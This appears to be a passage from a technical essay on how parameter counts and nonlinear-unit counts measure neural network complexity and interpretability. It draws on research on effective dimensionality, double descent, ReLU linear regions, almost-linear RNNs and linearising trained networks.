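where z is a positive constant. A direction with a curvature far above z adds almost 1 to the total, and one with a curvature far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01, so three parameters count as about 1.5.

Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. The loss around the trained values looked constant in 2,000 of the 2,181 directions. When they moved the parameters along the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the parameter vector, the classifier still gave every point the same label as before. A move about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

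Maddox and colleagues use effective dimensionality mainly to explain double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls, then rises as the model begins to fit noise, then falls again once the model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. The parameter count doesn't explain the second fall. When they trained wider and wider image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), effective dimensionality fell along with the error once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data. So of two networks that fit the data, the one with more parameters could have the lower effective dimensionality.

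But effective dimensionality can change even when the function stays the same. Suppose a model computes v·ReLU(wx) with v = w = 1, and correctly outputs 1 for its only training example, x = 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvatures are v² + w² = 2 and 0, so with z = 1 the effective dimensionality is 2/3. Rescaling the unit to w = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises the larger curvature to 100.01 and the effective dimensionality to 0.99. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare only models with the same parameterisation.

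Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, revisited well-known examples of double descent in decision trees, boosting (which adds trees that correct earlier ones) and linear regression, and traced them to how parameters were counted. In the original tree experiment, the researchers first added parameters by giving a single tree more leaves. When it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. The error started its second fall exactly at this switch. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves or only the number of trees, there was no second fall. They could also move or remove the peak in error by switching earlier.

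In linear regression, the change happens when the number of weights passes the number of training examples, n. Beyond that point, infinitely many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Curth and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to condensing the inputs into n new features, without using the answers, then fitting one weight to each. With 10,000 examples and 50,000 weights, the model therefore fits only 10,000 numbers to the answers.

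They replace the raw count with an effective number of parameters. All these models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers. To get the effective number, they add up the squared weights for each new input, average these sums over the inputs, and multiply by n, the number of training examples. A model that averages the answers of the k most similar training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so the squares add up to 1/k and the effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, that is 10,000 if the model copies the single nearest answer and 100 if it averages the nearest 100. Plotting error against this number turns all three double-descent curves into ordinary U shapes.

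Curth and colleagues deliberately exclude deep networks, so this recount does not replace effective dimensionality for those networks. But they argue that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not decrease once there are more weights than examples. Maddox and colleagues had presented a linear example in which it fell along with the error. If z and the scale of the features stay fixed, the algebra supports Curth and colleagues, because adding a feature never lowers any of the ranked eigenvalues.

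Both measures are of limited use for inspection because they are about prediction. The 181 directions that mattered in the spiral classifier were combinations of its parameters, and such combinations need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### A whole dataset in one parameter

A parameter count can also understate how flexible a model is. A classifier that labels x positive when sin(ωx) is above zero and negative when it is below has only one parameter, ω. Yet for every labelling of the m points 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(m−1), some value of ω produces that labelling.

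One suitable ω is 2πα, where α is the binary fraction whose digits are 0 for each positive label and 1 for each negative label, in order, followed by a final 1. Whole turns don't change the sine, so only the fractional part of αx matters. Doubling x moves the binary digits of αx one place to the left, so at each successive point the fractional part begins with the next label's digit. If that digit is 0, the angle is less than half a turn and the sine is positive, and if it is 1, the angle is more than half a turn and the sine is negative. For example, the labels positive, negative, negative, positive give the binary fraction 0.01101, which is 0.40625 in decimal. At the points 1, 2, 4 and 8, the fractional parts of αx are 0.40625, 0.8125, 0.625 and 0.25, which give the correct signs.

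Since m can be arbitrarily large, this one-parameter classifier has infinite VC dimension. Bartlett and colleagues' bounds do not apply because they are for networks of piecewise linear units, and a sine is not piecewise linear. The points do have to be chosen suitably. For example, no value of ω labels the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as positive, positive, negative and positive, respectively.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, extends the idea from labels to any list of values between 0 and 1. His formula is

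f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

where x = 0, 1, 2, … is the position in the list, τ is the number of binary digits for each value, and α is the only parameter. Multiplying by 2^(xτ) moves the binary digits of arcsin(√α)/π to the left by xτ places. The squared sine discards the whole-number part, so the next τ digits determine the output, to within a small error. By choosing α, Boué makes the same formula produce outlines of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour images of 3,072 values each.

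All the information is in the digits of α. For 1,000 values at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones, far more than standard computer arithmetic can hold. Boué points out that nothing has been compressed or learned, and that the formula cannot predict any value beyond the ones it encodes. At 8 bits per value, one of his images would take 24,576 bits. This one-parameter model would therefore need slightly more bits than a 750-parameter model that can classify MNIST, which takes 24,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter.

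A parameter count is a poor measure of how much information a network stores unless the precision of each parameter is also given. Morris and colleagues found that ordinary training makes little use of extra precision. But precision matters when people compete to make a model small. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reviews a contest in which several entrants improved their results by quantizing, or storing each weight in fewer bits.

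### The same parameters, used hundreds of times

A small network can also carry out a very long computation by reusing its weights. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which solves puzzles such as Sudoku with a single two-layer network. The model keeps a current answer and a separate list of working numbers. In each round, it updates the working numbers six times and then the answer once, using the same network each time, and repeats this sequence until it has done it three times. One round therefore uses the network 21 times, for a total of 42 layers. A run has up to 16 rounds, or 336 uses and 672 layers.

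The Sudoku version has 5 million parameters and solved 87.4% of a set of very hard puzzles. When the same parameters were reused less, with only two updates of the working numbers before each answer and two repetitions per round, a round had 12 layers instead of 42 and accuracy fell to 73.7%. Using separate networks for the answer and the working numbers doubled the parameters to 10 million but lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%.

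*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) estimates how much computation a model needs by multiplying the parameters of a shared block by the number of times the model applies the block, and counting all other parameters once. If all 5 million of TRM's parameters are in the shared network, this gives about 1.7 billion for a full run. The 5 million parameters limit what training could have stored, but the larger count is a better guide to the work of following a single answer by hand. Reuse leaves an inspector only two layers of weights to study, but the inputs to those layers change at every step, so the same unit may serve different purposes early and late in the run.

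Some successors to TRM may be easier to study in this respect. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes models trained so that repeated updates settle on a stable state, which is the solution. An inspector could ask why that state is stable without following every step that led to it.

Stating whether a parameter count includes embeddings is especially important for recursive models. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) compares a model that applies a two-layer block repeatedly, to an effective depth of 20 layers, with one that has 20 independent layers. The second model has about ten times as many parameters as the first when embeddings are excluded, but only 1.68 times as many when they are included. These ratios imply that embeddings make up roughly nine-tenths of the recursive model's parameters.

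Embeddings also complicate TRM's best-known figure. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that a 7-million-parameter version scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). Along with each puzzle, the model receives an identifier that it looks up in an embedding table. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing this identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero, even with the puzzle unchanged. It concludes that much of the model's effective capacity may be in the table, which is not counted in the recursive network's 7 million parameters.

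### The smallest transformer that can add

The rules of a 2026 contest had to settle many of these questions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could to add two ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. He then opened the challenge to everyone, requiring entries to get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights chosen by hand had 10. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a version for trained models with the same accuracy requirement.

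Papailiopoulos counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and entrants took advantage of this. The 62-parameter model uses the same weights for several of its attention matrices, and again for its embeddings and its output layer. Numbers that tell the network where each digit is in the sequence count if training sets them, but not if the designer fixes them in advance. The rules also require that the program running the network would work unchanged for a different task, to stop entrants from moving the work into ordinary code. The listed rules don't limit numerical precision, and two of the hand-made entries use 64-bit numbers.

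Papailiopoulos explains the gap between 10 and 62 parameters by noting that training has to find a trained solution, whereas a person can write down a hand-made one. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that large networks may be easier to train because they have many more solutions. Some parameters may therefore be there mainly to help training succeed.

Excluding fixed constants from a measure of size is harder to justify. One hand-made entry with 36 parameters sets how attention changes with distance using the logarithm of 10, which suits the place values of decimal digits. That constant contains information about how to add, but the count excludes it because the designer fixed it. A few such constants would hardly matter in a billion-parameter model. But the smallest entry has only ten parameters, which take up 80 bytes at 64 bits each, so most of what enables it to add is in the code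 that defines its architecture.

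## Why might the number of nonlinear units matter more?

A network without nonlinear units reduces to a single linear layer, so an inspector can answer most questions about it with standard linear algebra. The inspector can find every change to the input that leaves the output the same, and can rank the directions in the input by how strongly the network amplifies them. For a linear recurrent network, the matrix's eigenvalues show how each component changes over any number of steps. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.99 shrinks by half every 69 steps, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 keeps growing. The inspector can therefore calculate the network's state after a million steps without running it.

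These methods take longer for larger matrices, but the increase is manageable. Doubling the width of a linear network makes the standard matrix decompositions take about eight times as long, whereas adding a single ReLU can double the number of separate matrices to analyse. This is the main reason to think that the number of nonlinear units matters more than the number of parameters.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

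A ReLU is on when the number it receives is positive and off otherwise. Its behaviour is linear in either state, so a ReLU network is nonlinear only because its units switch. The list of which units are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The network then computes

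W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

which is linear plus a constant for as long as D stays the same. A linear region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. Deeper networks have one D per layer and collapse in the same way within each region.

Here is a function with one input and two ReLUs:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

When x is zero or less, both units are off and T is 0. Between 0 and ½, only the first is on and T is 2x. Above ½, both are on and T is 2 − 2x. The graph is flat, then rises and falls like a tent, so there are three linear regions. Two units could have four on/off patterns, but the fourth, with only the second unit on, would need x to be at most 0 and above ½ at once.

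A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N activation patterns, because each unit is either on or off. The ceiling is lower for a single hidden layer with more units than inputs. Each unit switches at a flat boundary, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. Let R(H, M) be the largest number of regions that H such boundaries can make in a space of M dimensions. The last boundary is itself a space of M − 1 dimensions, so the other H − 1 boundaries cut it into at most R(H − 1, M − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, which gives

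R(H, M) = R(H − 1, M) + R(H − 1, M − 1).

With no boundaries there is one region, and working upwards from there gives

R(H, M) = (H choose 0) + (H choose 1) + … + (H choose M)

where (H choose k) is the number of ways to pick k units out of H. For ten units and three inputs, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, far below 2^10 = 1,024. It is also the largest number of pieces that ten straight cuts can make of a cake.

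The number of units alone does not determine the number of regions, because arranging the same units in more layers can produce more regions. Ten ReLUs in one layer with a single input make at most 11 regions. Applying the function T five times in a row also takes ten ReLUs but makes 32 regions between 0 and 1, because each application folds that interval in half and stretches it back to full length.

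With 20 ReLUs, a computer could go through all 1,048,576 on/off patterns and analyse the matrix for each. With 300, there are more patterns than atoms in the observable universe. An MLP layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, could have at most about 2^2,487 regions if its neurons were ReLUs. GPT-2 Small's neurons use a smooth function of similar shape, so their regions have no sharp edges. But trained networks typically use far fewer regions than the maximum, and some verification programs do split a proof into cases according to which units are on.

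### Leaving the neurons out

One way to deal with nonlinear units is to study networks that have few of them. When Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic began to analyse transformer circuits in 2021, they used models with at most two layers, which had attention but no MLPs. Removing the MLPs takes away two-thirds of the parameters in a standard block, but it helped the analysis mainly because it takes away all the neurons.

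Attention is still nonlinear, but an attention layer is linear once its softmax weights are fixed. Each head adds a linear function of the lists at earlier positions to the list at the current one. A researcher can then multiply out the whole model into a sum of paths from input to output. A model with two layers of 12 heads has one path that skips every head, 24 that go through a single head and 144 that go through one head in each layer. Each of these 169 paths is a product of matrices that can be examined separately. The attention scores need their own analysis, but they also come from a product of matrices.

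An MLP between the layers would prevent this expansion, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3. Each path's contribution would depend on what the other paths had added. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made much less progress with MLPs, which are a large part of real language models.

### Linear regions as the parts to explain

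In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) focused instead on the nonlinear units. They proposed describing a network by its linear regions, which they called polytopes because they have flat sides. Researchers had usually worked with individual neurons or with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Neurons often respond to unrelated things. One in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, and relies on its nonlinear units to suppress the interference between them.

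Directions often have clearer meanings than neurons, but their effects can change when activations are scaled. In a linear network without biases, doubling every activation in a layer doubles every class score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. However, a unit that computes ReLU(h − 1) is off when h is 0.8 and on when h doubles to 1.6. When Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah.

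No unit switches inside a polytope, so a direction has the same effect throughout it. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of only one unit. In a network with one hidden layer, switching that unit changes the matrix W₂DW₁ only by the product of one column of W₂ and one row of W₁. Unless those weights are unusually large, the network transforms inputs in the two polytopes similarly. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes with similar transformations, which would greatly reduce the number of things to explain.

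They tested whether these boundaries are related to meaning. To measure the density of boundaries between two images, they counted the units whose on-off state differed and divided by the distance between the images' activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. In GPT-2 Small, grouping activations only by which units were on also brought together related text, such as terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

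Black and colleagues also predicted that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where the activation crossed many polytope boundaries, but this was only partly right. They found a dense shell of boundaries when scaling down, but the class also changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries. They also found directions that kept a single meaning across many polytopes. If most features are like that, there is far less to explain than the number of polytopes suggests, and a linear description would lose little. Black and colleagues say they are not sure the gains from using polytopes are worth the extra complexity, and they had not yet managed to use polytopes to break a network's representations into features that could be understood independently.

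### A recurrent network with adjustable nonlinearity

In most architectures, adding nonlinear units also adds parameters, so their effects are hard to separate. The almost-linear recurrent network (AL-RNN) largely avoids this problem. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer et al., 2024) introduced it to model systems that change over time, such as the weather or brain activity. The network learns from a recorded series of observations and must then generate similar behaviour on its own.

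Its state z is a list of M numbers, and each step updates the list by the rule

new z = A·z + W·Φ(z) + c.

The function Φ leaves the first M − P numbers unchanged and applies a ReLU to each of the last P. A is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each entry of z by its own constant. W is a full M × M matrix that connects all the entries to one another, and c is a list of M constants. The rule has M² + 2M parameters for every P, or 440 when M is 20, although some entries of A are redundant for the linear units. With P = 0 the network is linear, and with P = 20 it has up to 1,048,576 linear regions.

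For a given activation pattern, the update becomes

new z = (A + WD)·z + c

where D has a 1 on the diagonal for each linear unit and each ReLU that is on, and a 0 for each ReLU that is off. There are at most 2^P such patterns, however large M is. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives each region a label of P digits, called its symbol. As the network runs, its state moves from region to region and produces a sequence of symbols.

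A network with one unit and three parameters illustrates this. With M = P = 1, A = 2, W = −4 and c = 1, the update is 1 + 2z when the unit is off and 1 − 2z when it is on. Starting from 0.1, the state goes to 0.8, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, so the symbols are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The distance between two nearby states doubles at each step while they are in the same region. A difference of one millionth grows to about 1 in 20 steps, which makes the system chaotic. A linear network can also double differences, but its state then grows without limit, whereas the switch in this network keeps the state between −1 and 1.

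Brenner and colleagues prove that the symbol sequences preserve important topological properties of the system. An inspector can use the symbols to draw a graph with one node for each region and an arrow for each transition. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists other information the sequence provides, including how much time the network spends in each region, how often it switches regions, and whether the dynamics in each region are stable.

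Brenner and colleagues trained AL-RNNs on the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard three-variable examples of chaos. The networks recovered the simplest piecewise-linear descriptions already known from mathematics, using only data. Earlier recurrent networks made entirely of ReLUs had also reproduced chaotic systems well, but they needed so many regions that analysing them one by one was impractical.

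Networks can also model real recordings with few nonlinear units. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) describes an AL-RNN with 25 units, only six of them ReLUs, trained on the membrane voltage of a cortical neuron. It has at most 64 regions, compared with about 34 million if all 25 units were ReLUs. The researchers also computed the boundary between states that lead to one choice and those that lead to the other in another AL-RNN with six ReLUs, trained to choose between two options.

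### How much nonlinearity different tasks need

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) kept the total number of units fixed for each task and varied how many were ReLUs. In their version of the almost-linear RNN, each ReLU adds one parameter. For their largest networks, going from no ReLUs to 128 raises the number of parameters in A, W and c from 16,512 to 16,640, or less than 1%. Any large change in behaviour must therefore come from the nonlinearity.

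| Task | No ReLUs | With ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | Works well | No significant gain, even with 100 |
| Recognising a digit from its pixels in sequence | Works well | Modest gain, largest at an intermediate number |
| Recalling eight symbols after 200 steps | Above chance but unreliable | Often perfect with one, worse with many |
| Adding the two marked numbers in a long series | Impossible | Error lower by orders of magnitude with one |
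| Applying whichever of two rules a cue indicates | Chance level | Near-perfect with one |
| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | Solves two | One improves nearly all the others |
| Turning commands into sequences of actions | 20–30% correct | Over 99.9% with 32 in each of two networks |

The film-review network has a particularly simple mechanism. Its state moves along a single line, towards one end for words such as "worst" and towards the other for praise, and this line accounts for 98% of the variation in the state. Some tasks, such as the addition task, need a nonlinear unit because a linear network must give each number in the series a fixed weight, whether or not the number is marked. One ReLU lets the network jump to a new state when a marked number arrives and follow the same linear rule the rest of the time.

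In the recall task, Brenner and Koppe examined one network that had a single ReLU and made no errors on the test sequences. It used one of its two regions to read and reproduce the symbols and the other to store them during the delay. Networks made entirely of ReLUs did worst on this task and spread their computation over hundreds of regions. All these networks had almost the same number of parameters, so this is good evidence that the number of nonlinear units can affect how readable a mechanism is at a fixed parameter count.

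The networks trained on eleven tasks showed a similar effect. Those with a few ReLUs used the same regions for related tasks. For example, tasks that required a response towards a stimulus grouped together, and so did tasks that required the opposite response. When all 64 units were ReLUs, the networks used largely separate regions for each task, and these relationships disappeared. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs were the most accurate, but with 500, the fully nonlinear networks were.

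The last task in the table used one network to read a command, such as "run opposite left after walk right", and another to produce the actions. Accuracy could reach 99% when the reading network was linear and the network producing the actions had 64 ReLUs. When the network producing the actions was linear instead, accuracy stayed below 80% however many ReLUs the reading network had. The location of the ReLUs therefore mattered as well as their number. Using ReLUs for all 128 units in both networks lowered accuracy to about 96%.

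Brenner and Koppe varied only the recurrent part of the network, so these results do not mean that judging a film review takes no nonlinearity. The words reached it as embeddings from an earlier model that already separated positive from negative ones, and the digits first passed through convolutional layers. The researchers also judged for themselves which mechanisms were interpretable, and didn't test whether other people found them easier to follow.

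### Fixed points and the fewest regions

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, derive a minimum number of regions from a system's fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. Let F be the matrix A + WD for some region. A fixed point there must satisfy z = Fz + c, or

(I − F)z = c

where I is the identity matrix. If I − F is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution. If the solution lies inside the region, it is a fixed point, and if it lies outside, the region has none. Each region therefore contains at most one fixed point, and a network that reproduces Q of them needs at least Q regions. Since P ReLUs allow at most 2^P regions, P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up.

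The one-unit network above has a fixed point in each of its two regions, at 1/3 when the unit is on and −1 when it is off. The Lorenz system has three fixed points, so a network needs at least three regions, and therefore at least two ReLUs, to reproduce them all. Tamura and Tanaka's main example is a version of the Chua system, a model of a chaotic electronic circuit, whose trajectories form three scrolls. This version has five fixed points, so a network needs at least five regions to reproduce them. Two ReLUs allow at most four regions, so the network needs at least three ReLUs.

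The proof assumes that the fixed points are isolated and do not lie on a boundary, and that the network visits the regions that contain them. A network that meets the minimum may still fail, because the system may also need regions without fixed points to connect the others. Even when a small network could represent the system, training may not find the right parameters.

Tamura and Tanaka therefore trained larger networks and then reduced them. Each network had 20 units and began with ten ReLUs. After training, they recorded which regions the network visited and which of these contained fixed points. Making one ReLU linear removes its boundary and merges the regions on either side. They searched for sets of ReLUs that they could make linear without merging regions that contained different fixed points. In one three-scroll network, this reduced the visited regions from 31 to five and the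 ReLUs from ten to three.

A reduced graph of regions does not guarantee a working network, so they retrained each reduced network, starting from the larger network's parameters and using its behaviour as a guide. Over the first 200 rounds of training, they gradually replaced each chosen ReLU with the function (1 − a)·max(0, x) + a·x, increasing a from 0 to 1. The table compares this method with training small networks directly. Each method used 30 initial networks and whichever low number of ReLUs worked best for direct training.

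| System | Fixed points | Fewest ReLUs by the formula | Regions required for success | Success, trained directly | Success, reduced and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-scroll Chua | 5 | 3 | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 4-scroll Chua | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| 5-scroll Chua | 9 | 4 | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, with four wings | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0% | 15% |

For the five-scroll system, only five of the 30 larger networks produced any candidate with nine regions, so the success rate could not have been higher than 17%. For the Dadras system, another chaotic system with three variables, the simplest successful networks had five regions with a fixed point and one without.

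Tamura and Tanaka also tested networks that had to store two or three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. A network succeeded if it had exactly one stable fixed point near each combination of stored values. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% for two bits with four ReLUs, and from 29% to 78% for three bits with six.

Success depended partly on which ReLUs became linear. In a comparison on the three-scroll system without guidance from the larger network, about 80% of the reduced networks succeeded when Tamura and Tanaka chose the ReLUs by their method, but only 21% did when they made the same number of other ReLUs in the same networks linear. Two networks with the same parameter count, number of nonlinear units and starting parameters can therefore end up with very different dynamics.

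For the four chaotic systems, a network counted as successful only if it had the right number of fixed points and visited regions, but their positions did not have to be right. In the retrained networks, about 99% of the fixed points were close to their targets for the three-scroll system, but only 22% were for the Dadras system. A network can therefore have a simple graph of regions and still model the system poorly.

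### Why they count visited regions

Tamura and Tanaka measure a network's simplicity by the number of regions it visits, because each region has a separate linear rule that an inspector has to understand. P determines only how many regions are possible. The three-scroll network with ten ReLUs had 1,024 possible regions but visited 31, so someone trying to explain its trajectories has only 31 matrices to examine.

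Networks that visit the same number of regions can also have different values of P. The reduced candidates for the four-scroll system all had seven regions, but they had between three and six ReLUs. One example for the five-scroll system was reduced to nine regions but kept six ReLUs, although four would be enough by the formula. Judged by P alone, networks with the same number of regions would seem to differ in complexity, even though they have equally many linear rules to explain. Brenner and Koppe found a more extreme case in their addition task, where fully nonlinear networks often kept many of their ReLUs so far from zero that they hardly ever switched and therefore behaved almost linearly.

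Unlike a count of units, a count of visited regions depends on the run. Tamura and Tanaka counted 29 regions for one reduction of a three-bit memory network when they built its graph, but only 27 in a separate run of 6,000 steps. A longer run or an unusual input may reach regions that nobody has examined. Counting visited regions is therefore suited to explaining observed behaviour. A proof about every possible state would also have to cover the unvisited regions, or show that the network can never enter them.

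## When does the number of nonlinear units mislead?

The number of nonlinear units can overstate how hard a network is to interpret. The main argument for counting them is that N ReLUs can have up to 2^N activation patterns, but trained networks have far fewer. Many of their units hardly ever switch, and researchers can make others linear with a modest loss of accuracy. The count can also understate the difficulty, because one unit of an unusual type can approximate almost any function, and ordinary units can together compute far more features than there are units.

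### Units that rarely switch

A count of nonlinear units includes ReLUs that are off for every input, which contribute nothing, and ReLUs that are on for every input, which are linear. *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks* (Chen, Gamst and Walker, 2016) reports how many units were dead in networks with three inputs and 20 layers of 64 ReLUs. After five training steps on 1,000 points of random noise, 5% of the units in the third layer output zero for every point, as did 20% in the tenth layer and 30% in the twentieth. After so few steps, these figures mostly reflect the random starting weights, and further training could make some of the dead units active.

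Other units switch, but only rarely. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, score each ReLU in bits. If p is the share of the data for which the unit is on, its score is the entropy

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A unit that never switches scores 0, one that is on for half of the data scores 1, and one that is on for 1% of the data scores 0.08. The complexity of a whole layer is the entropy of its activation pattern, so two units that always switch together count as one. A layer of 64 units may therefore have a complexity of 50 bits on one dataset and 5 bits on another.

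### Possible and realised regions

Suppose a network has 96 ReLUs in three layers of 32. With suitable weights, each layer can fold a line segment into 32 pieces, as the tent function T folds it into two. Together, the three layers make 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 linear regions along the segment. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, trained networks of this shape on MNIST and counted regions along straight lines through the input space. They found roughly 96 regions, or one per ReLU, and only slightly more when the networks were trained to memorise wrong labels.

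They also prove a bound for networks with random weights and biases. If the network has N ReLUs and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

where T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how spread out the biases are. Depth does not appear in the formula. For two inputs, a related rough argument predicts N²/2 regions over the whole plane, which is 4,608 for 96 ReLUs. Networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained to memorise random labels for 5,000 random points started with about that many regions, and the number never rose by more than a small factor.

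Deep networks have few regions because extra ones require a unit to switch on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves. The unit's own input must keep crossing its threshold, which takes very large or precisely coordinated weights. Random starting weights are neither, and training seldom makes them so. However, nothing guarantees that T stays small during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental, and it comes from small, fully connected ones. The regions also tend to have simple shapes. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) reports that the regions have far fewer faces than they could, even as training adds regions.

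Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) prove in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that, for networks with a single input, the average number of points where the slope changes, divided by the number of ReLUs, approaches 1 as randomly initialised layers become wider. This partly supports counting units, because it suggests that the number of units, N, is a fair estimate of how many regions a line will cross in an ordinary network of any depth, and that it is a mistake to reason from 2^N instead.

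That relationship depends on the usual methods of training. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes networks whose starting weights fold the input many times. When fitted to simple one-dimensional curves, these networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than networks with standard starting weights. An inspector who does not know how a network was trained therefore cannot assume that it has few regions.

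Adding units can also add little capacity. Chen and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four layers of 64 ReLUs to fit up to 2,500 values of pure noise, then summed the squares of the outputs. A perfect fit to 2,500 values would give a total of about 2,500, but the networks reached about 370, 580 and 600. The largest network had twice as many units as the smallest and about 12,800 parameters, enough to fit the noise perfectly, but its fourth layer raised the total by only 3%.

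### Making trained units linear

Removing nonlinearity from a trained network tests directly how much of it the network needs. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, replaced each ReLU with a unit that multiplies negative inputs by an adjustable slope α, which is 0 for a ReLU and 1 for a linear unit. In the convolutional networks, all the evaluations of one filter share a slope. They then resumed training with an added penalty of

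ω · Σ |1 − α|^½

which pushes the slopes towards 1, more strongly for larger ω. Once a slope passed 0.99, they fixed it at 1, and that unit stayed linear.

The table shows accuracy on test images before and after many units were made linear. The last column shows accuracy for new networks trained from scratch with the same units linear.

| Task | Network | Original | Linearised after training | Trained from scratch |
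|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 without shortcuts | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet110 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet56 | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet56 without shortcuts | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch with fewer nonlinear units did about as well as one that had some removed after training. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the networks trained from scratch did worse, by almost ten points in one case. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff conclude that much of the nonlinearity helps early in training and goes unused later. Some nonlinear units, like some parameters, may mainly help training succeed.

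The losses of 1.6 to 3.5 points look larger when compared with the original error rates. For the first network in the table, the error rate rises by almost half, from 7.3% to 10.8%. Explaining the linearised network doesn't explain how the original network got those extra images right.

One way to describe the remaining nonlinear units is the average path length, which is the average number of nonlinear units on a route from input to output. A network with four layers of four nonlinear units and a shortcut around them has 256 routes through the layers, each with four nonlinear units, and one route along the shortcut with none. If the shortcut gets half the weight in the average, the average path length is 2. Making half the units in each layer linear lowers it to 1, although the longest route still has four nonlinear units.

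For a given task and penalty, the remaining nonlinear units had nearly the same average depth and width regardless of the original network's size. Their average depth was greater for harder tasks. An inspector who counted the original units would therefore learn more about the designer's choices than about how much nonlinear computation the task needs.

### Why counting regions does not solve the problem

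A unit that never switches adds nothing to Tamura and Tanaka's count of visited regions, but the count gives every region equal weight. The tent function T has two regions between 0 and 1 and rises to a height of 1. A row of a hundred tents with the same slopes, each 0.01 wide, has 200 regions but never rises above 0.01.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure called absolute deviation, which reverses that ranking. It is the area between the network's output along the path from one input to another and the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends. For T, the straight line is flat at 0 and the area is ½. For the hundred small tents, the area is 0.005. T is therefore a hundred times more nonlinear by absolute deviation, although the small tents are a hundred times more complex by region count.

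Gamba and colleagues compared the two measures on trained image classifiers. They followed a closed path from each of 1,024 training images through slightly shifted copies of that image. In ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised, the number of regions along these paths rose steadily with width. Absolute deviation rose only until the networks were just wide enough to fit every training label. Beyond that width it fell, along with the error on new images. The wider networks had more regions, but neighbouring regions were more alike.

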